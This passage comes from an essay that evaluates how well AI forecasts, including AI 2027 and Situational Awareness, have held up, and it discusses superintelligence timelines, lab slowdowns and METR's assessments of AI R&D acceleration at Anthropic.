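*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to study longer waits. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers lose little by waiting, since they can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures are rough, because they come from a family of models whose forecasts had just proved far from what METR reported. But they would have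 to be wrong by a factor of more than ten for Anthropic's six-week delay to postpone superintelligence by even a month.

Support for slowing down is broader than these steps suggest. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a request from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies for the US government to help develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to a headline in The AI Daily Brief. But the letter asks for the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now. The scenario was wrong that a leading company would make no concession before late 2027, but has so far been right that research would continue at nearly full speed.

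### Have the technical forecasts done better?

Two of the four technical claims in the table were hits, one was mixed and one was a miss. None of the five claims about governments and companies was a clear hit. This fits the nuclear record, in which calculations about weapons held up better than claims about what governments would do with them.

Dubach found that eight predictions about technology and infrastructure in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had come true by May 2026, while eight about politics and the economy had failed. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted, for instance, that electric power would limit data center construction more than chips would. Dubach argues that a vivid story with specific dates works well when it follows a regular trend, such as the growth in computing power, and badly when it depends on elections and coalitions.

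The explanation is plausible, but the count of eight against eight is less reliable than it looks. At least one of the failures had partly reversed within six months, and the deadlines for others have not passed. The total also depends heavily on which claims someone chooses to score. The scorecard that faulted Aschenbrenner on open models covered only eight predictions from the same essay, and it listed three as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to grade.

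A less selective record comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review by investors that ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades all of them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Even predicting only a year ahead, people who follow AI for a living were fully right slightly less than half the time. Without probabilities or a baseline, it is unclear whether that was a good result.

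There are also exceptions in both directions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario that predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports. This political prediction came true the following year, although *AI 2027* says the scenario also got many things wrong. In the survey forecast about mathematics, the typical AI researcher was off by about 28 years, a larger miss than any political forecast in the table. Technical forecasters have had an advantage mainly because new results keep correcting them.

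### Where feedback is fast and where there is none

The nuclear strategists did not hear from Soviet officers until the 1990s, when many of the strategists were already dead. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, had graded its predictions for 2025 by mid-February 2026. Anyone can follow benchmark scores and company revenue almost month by month, and at least some forecasters have learned from them. Todd says he had corrected both of his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterward.

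Evidence about what happens inside the companies is much harder to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take the most important part of the finding on trust.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace that AI could plausibly explain. In November the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models from July had already crossed a related early-warning threshold. If a team with 11 weeks of access can't settle the matter, a rival government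 watching from outside would find it even harder, as MAIM's critics expect.

Strategists get no feedback on some questions. If Anthropic's delay makes its next model safer, nobody will be able to observe an accident that the delay prevented. Benchmark data can't show how a government would behave if it thought a rival was months from superintelligence, because no government has yet been in that position.

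Forecasts can also change what they predict. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and the forecasters behind the scenario now propose delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments took their advice, superintelligence would not arrive in 2027, but that would be little evidence about whether it could have. The forecasters at least state in advance that their latest forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development, as Kennedy stated his condition when he warned about the spread of the bomb. However, a serious slowdown would leave those forecasts untestable.
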